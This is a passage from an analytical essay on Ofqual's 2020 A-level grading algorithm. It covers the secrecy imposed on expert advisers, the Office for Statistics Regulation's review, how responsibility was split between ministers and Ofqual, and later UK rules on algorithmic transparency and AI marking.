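Besides the risk of schools using the formula before results day, Ofqual had other good reasons for some secrecy. Advisers might see results from identifiable schools. Experts may also be less willing to suggest a half-formed idea, or to admit that a method has problems, if they expect newspapers to report it.

The RSS had already accepted nearly all of this. It had told Ofqual that advisers should not give a running commentary or reveal confidential information about schools or the models under test. In Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, Westlake says the RSS was "perfectly happy" for participants not to leak discussions while they were going on, but he calls the five years a "real problem".

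Taylor's defence does little to justify that period. He wrote that members should be able to see confidential data without fear of it becoming public "during the deliberative process". But Ofqual had finished deliberating by 13 August 2020, and the agreement ran for more than four years after that. School data would still have needed protection, and perhaps so would the names of people who made particular remarks in meetings. From results day onwards, Ofqual could have kept those secret while letting advisers talk about the method and the reasons for choosing it. That would have met most of the objections on both sides, but the letters contain no sign that anyone proposed it.

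The freedom to speak afterwards matters because people draw conclusions from an adviser's silence. Silence is some evidence that advisers were satisfied if they were free to object in public, but it shows very little if they signed an agreement like Ofqual's, because they may simply be keeping their word. Yet when the row broke, Ofqual's spokesperson defended the model by citing the "advice, guidance, insight and expertise" of a group whose members could not freely describe what they had seen.

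Advisers who were free to speak publicly might have strengthened Ofqual's position. A statistician with no ties to the exam system could have told the public that Ofqual had tried the obvious alternatives and that they were worse. Such a statement would have been especially credible from Nason, who had published criticisms of the method. Ofqual would have risked him saying the opposite, but support from an adviser who could not criticise the model would have been little evidence in its favour.

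In its letter to the OSR, the RSS also argued for openness on the grounds that fairness is not a statistical concept and reasonable people disagree about it. People should be able to judge a procedure before they know who will gain or lose from it. Once students had their grades, it was hard to discuss the rule for small classes without thinking about which schools had benefited.

On 24 August Westlake was still complaining that the minutes of the discussions about the model were not public. Ofqual's board minutes from as far back as 13 May were still drafts awaiting approval in mid-September, according to its *Board Minutes* (2020).

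Ofqual moved faster on data. Taylor had said in his August letter that it was exploring how to let outside researchers use the full data set through a secure service run by the Office for National Statistics. By December, according to its *Data Sharing Advisory Committee minutes* (2020), Ofqual was developing the plan with Ofsted, the Department for Education and UCAS as partners. One of the aims listed in Ofqual's *Data Sharing Advisory Committee Terms of Reference* (2021) is to "build relationships with the statistical community". Dickens reported in *Ofqual forms new data expert group to help ‘rebuild trust’* that Julius Weinberg, a former chair of Ofqual, would lead a new expert group on data and that he acknowledged a perception of secrecy. With the data, researchers could test other ways of calculating the 2020 grades, but they would still need the minutes or the advisers themselves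 to find out why Ofqual had chosen this one.

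## Who should check and answer for a public algorithm

Better data would help researchers work out how accurate the 2020 model was. Whether students should have had to accept such a model, and who was responsible when they didn't, are separate questions. People arguing about the grades often answered one of these questions when asked another.

At the House of Commons Education Committee's hearing on 2 September 2020, Meadows told the chair that about 0.2% of results were potentially anomalous, according to the committee's transcript. Another MP, Christian Wakeford, later rejected that figure, citing stories of straight-A students who had received Ds. At A level, 0.2% would be roughly 1,400 grades, yet in the 2019 test about four grades in ten were wrong. The figures differ so much because Ofqual was looking for grades that stood out, such as a low grade for one exceptional student at a school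 that had otherwise graded cautiously, while a B that should have been an A looks normal to everyone except the student.

Taylor explained the problem of acceptance using the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In an ordinary year, about 200 of them would slip up in the exam and get a B. A calculation that keeps national results steady has to give 200 of them a B without an exam, although all 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students.

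His example also shows that holding results steady can make individual grades less accurate. If all 1,000 students get an A, 800 of the grades are right. If the calculation picks 200 students at random for a B, 640 of the As and 40 of the Bs are right, or 680 in total. Marking students down improves accuracy only if more than half of them would have missed the A. So teachers who gave each student the most likely grade would have raised national results even without being lenient.

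The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Taylor answered in 2021 that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines", as Booth reported in *Ex-Ofqual chair*. He was right, but several groups of people contributed to the mistakes.

### The OSR's review

In 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation published the review that the RSS had asked for, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. It covers England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose regulators had each combined teachers' judgements with past results in a different way. The reviewers met the four regulators and read the published documents. They looked at the whole process, from the ministers' directions to the planned appeals, using the principles of trustworthiness, quality and value from the code for official statistics. They did not aim to judge any regulator's performance, and the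 RSS noted that the review was not meant to be technical.

The OSR concluded that all the teams had "acted with honesty and integrity". It relied heavily on what the regulators said and published, but the RSS, one of Ofqual's most persistent critics, said it had never accused anyone of bad faith.

The OSR was more critical of the confidence that the regulators had placed in their models. They had expected a model to predict a single grade for every student in every course while also maintaining national standards, and they had not fully communicated its limits. Ofqual's later evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry helps to explain why. In early April 2020 its expert group discussed a paper that recognised the danger of reading too much into a model. The paper assumed that Ofqual would deal with this through communication rather than by changing the method or the way it reported grades. At that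 stage Ofqual also intended certificates to give no sign of how it had calculated the grades, so people would have to learn of the model's limits from its public explanation alone.

Few people had checked individual grades before results day, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with mistakes. The OSR thought the resulting news stories about students graded far below their teachers' predictions could have been foreseen, and that quality checks should include such cases. Taylor explained that Ofqual had "very strong legal advice" against correcting obviously wrong grades at that stage, because the courts might then have rejected the whole approach. If the advice was sound, Ofqual needed to write human review into its rules in the spring, before it knew whose grades the review would change.

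The OSR also found "limited professional statistical consensus" on the methods. It accepted that time was short but thought wider technical challenge might have produced more agreement.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* lists 40 lessons for people who build models. These include asking at the outset whether a model is the right tool and testing whether the people affected will find the results acceptable. Where the regulators had done such testing, they had mostly asked about the process of calculating grades, not how it would affect individuals. The OSR also recommended that public bodies consult the National Statistician when developing advanced models of high public value, and that the person commissioning a model and the team building it have clear roles.

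The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models altogether. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, had already promised in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The RSS objected that without some statistical checks, that year's grades would again depend on how generously each school marked.

### Would people have accepted any algorithm?

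In Staufenberg's *The Interview*, Taylor, who resigned at the end of 2020, calls Ofqual's task "an unsolvable problem" because the grades had to be accurate, free of inflation and acceptable to the public. He distinguishes accuracy from legitimacy, and says people will not let predictive algorithms decide what happens to their lives. At the hearing he had argued more narrowly that the available information could not make the grades accurate enough. Better information might overcome that objection, but it would not help if people reject prediction itself.

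The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the public's much readier acceptance of the centre assessment grades, which replaced the calculated ones but were also predictions. Taylor answers that teachers' grades are in many ways more biased, and that their advantage was that they allowed a lot of grade inflation. But if that is why the public accepted them, students may have objected mainly to losing a grade.

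Teachers' grades did not satisfy everyone either. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was getting more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than about the original A-level results. Some came from students whose schools had refused to discuss a disappointing grade. These complaints fit another of Taylor's conclusions, that candidates need some way to affect their own results. Exams also disappoint people every year, but they give students a chance to do well.

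The comparison between the four nations gives Taylor some support, because their methods differed and none won public confidence. Scotland, by his account, gave teachers' grades more weight, but people found the results no more acceptable. So a better formula might not have made the public trust England's grades. But none of the four regulators published its full method in advance or won broad agreement among statisticians, so the comparison can't show whether doing either would have helped.

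In *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*, the Royal Statistical Society describes an alternative that it says Ofqual could have used legally and fairly. Statisticians would have looked for schools whose grades seemed implausible, and the exam boards would have queried those schools instead of recalculating nearly everyone's grades. National results would have risen more, but fewer students would have lost a grade they expected.

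Ofqual had about nine weeks to make such queries between the deadline for teachers' grades and results day. Some would have been easy to make, because some centres with a normal spread of past results had submitted only A*s and As, according to an official analysis quoted in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025). Queries would have done less to correct slightly optimistic grades at thousands of other centres.

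The RSS complained that there had never been an open public discussion of this choice. That is a little unfair, because Ofqual's April consultation had described a similar option, in which the exam boards would trust teachers' grades unless the statistics contradicted them. Ofqual said it preferred to rely more on past results, and 54% of respondents agreed while 33% disagreed. Overall, 89% supported the general aims of standardisation, but only 45% of teachers' unions and representative groups did.

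The consultation that Taylor cites as a sign of consensus gave people two weeks to respond, without the formula or an estimate of how many grades it would lower. Their agreement to a principle on those terms is weak evidence that they would accept a lower grade in August. Huy Duong, commenting under Booth's article, argued that fuller disclosure would have destroyed the consensus. Using data from one Oxford school, and without the formula, he had warned the Education Committee that the arrangements had almost no chance of being fair to individuals while also controlling grade inflation.

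More expertise could not have settled every dispute, however. The RSS itself had told the OSR that fairness is not a statistical concept, and the figures for poorer students illustrate this. Standardisation cut the share of grades at C or above by 10.42 percentage points among students from lower socioeconomic groups, and by 8.34 points among those from higher ones. MPs saw this as a disadvantage for poorer students, while Ofqual replied that the final gap between the groups was much the same as in earlier years. Both statements can be true, because teachers had been more generous to the poorer students. Statisticians can calculate both comparisons, but they have no special authority to say whether fairness means preserving the earlier gap or respecting the teachers' judgements.

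The two sides disagree less about grade inflation. The RSS thought the ceiling was too low, and Taylor now says that the government should have allowed more inflation and provided more university places. That would have had drawbacks too. Staufenberg points out that in 2021 teachers reported that students with top grades had received no offers, because universities had taken too many students the year before. In 2020, weighing these drawbacks was mainly the education secretary's job.

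### Ministers and Ofqual

By law, the education secretary sets policy. Ofqual is independent of ministers and answers to Parliament, but it must take into account any policy the education secretary puts in a formal direction. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual had to implement such a policy unless the policy directly contradicted its legal duties.

Ofqual told the Covid-19 Inquiry, in a statement published in October 2025, that a direction is not binding and that its board met on 1 April 2020 to consider how much weight to give Williamson's. The board chose to follow it. Taylor has said that opposing the government over a policy that schools and others supported would have been foolish. Few regulators would have tried in the first weeks of a pandemic, but the board still made a choice, and Ofqual shares responsibility for it.

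The government decided to cancel exams, although Ofqual had advised holding them if possible. In her statement to the Inquiry, Oldroyd, a director at the Department for Education, says that officials found no document showing exactly how the decision was made. She places it between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm on 18 March, and says that to the best of the department's knowledge it did not follow advice from its officials. The government's emergency committee formally agreed it at 4 pm.

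Responsibility for the model is harder to assign. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, suggested to Taylor that Ofqual alone had made the decisions about the algorithm, and Taylor agreed. Taylor later added that a board with members from the department and the exam boards had overseen the work. Oldroyd says that ministers commented on drafts but had no final say over what Ofqual published, and that the department was reassured by Ofqual's panel of experts.

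That panel sometimes challenged Ofqual. Tim Leunig, a member and economic adviser to the chancellor, wrote in early April that teachers would be too optimistic. He suggested collecting only rankings, with ties allowed, and letting statisticians correct them for unconscious bias. But he worked for the government and objected in private, so his objections could not serve as the independent public check that the RSS had in mind.

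Ministers also knew the risks. Julie Swan, an executive director at Ofqual, told MPs that Ofqual had called fair moderation of teachers' estimates "challenging, if not impossible" in its advice of 16 March. A paper for a ministerial group on 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction. On 7 August, six days before the results, Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office about outstanding students and small classes, including those at independent schools.

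The confusion was worst on the weekend after results day. Ofqual agreed rules for appeals based on mock exams with the department and Williamson's office, and published them at about 3 pm on Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to say they did not match his policy. Ofqual's board held an emergency meeting at about 10 pm, and Ofqual took the rules down. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided to award centre assessment grades, a decision the department later described as "one that the Department agreed with".

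This arrangement let ministers rely on Ofqual's expertise while Ofqual relied on their authority. Ofqual could judge how accurate the grades would be, and ministers could decide whether that was good enough, but nobody had to present both judgements together in public. The OSR's recommendation about clear roles would help if it meant a minister had to state, before results day, how many wrong grades the government would accept.

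### Later rules on algorithms and AI marking

The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies fill in a template explaining how an algorithmic tool works, why they use it and how it affects decisions, and the government publishes the records. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites the 2020 exam algorithm among the cases that show the need for such a standard.

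The standard was voluntary at first. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to follow it, and set out the details that December in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The requirement took effect in 2025 for departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). The government encourages other public bodies to follow the standard but does not require them to.

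Departments took time to comply. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for helping them adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would send in their records immediately. There were just over 70 records by May 2025. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions one for the Met Office's forecasting supercomputer and another for a tool that helps choose which vehicle-testing garages to inspect.

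According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools still unidentified in March. By April 2026, the total number of published records had reached 125.

Even if the requirement covers Ofqual, a non-ministerial department, it would probably have changed little in 2020. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows a body to withhold information that would let people game a process. Preventing this was one of Taylor's reasons for keeping the formula from schools, so Ofqual could still have withheld the formula until results day.

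A transparency record would not have made Ofqual repeat the 2019 test with imperfect rankings either, because the standard only requires a public body to describe its tool. An outside reviewer might well have asked for such a test. Ofqual had evidence to help it decide how imperfect to make the rankings, since the paper its experts discussed in early April cited research in which teachers' rankings correlated with students' actual performance at between 0.76 and 0.85.

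Ofqual has been stricter about artificial intelligence. In September 2023, it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that they could not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. In its policy paper, Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking and that AI could introduce bias, errors and a lack of transparency. The rule still applied in January 2026. Ofqual reissued the policy in July 2026 with more emphasis on innovation and growth, and the published summary of the new version does not mention the rule.

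In Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Bauckham, now Ofqual's chief regulator, says that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be difficult to run if AI had been the main marker. His reasoning seems partly influenced by the 2020 grading algorithm.

But the rule would probably not have stopped the 2020 algorithm. There were no exam scripts to mark, and the 2024 policy separates AI, which it describes as adaptive and autonomous, from ordinary statistical modelling. The Direct Centre Performance model applied a fixed formula, so it would count as statistical modelling, even though it set most students' grades without anyone reviewing them individually.

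None of these rules would have secured independent advisers either. The OSR's advice to consult the National Statistician comes closest, but it is only a recommendation, and a public body can consult someone without letting them publish their objections. The RSS's two statisticians would still have needed Ofqual to invite them on terms they were willing to sign.
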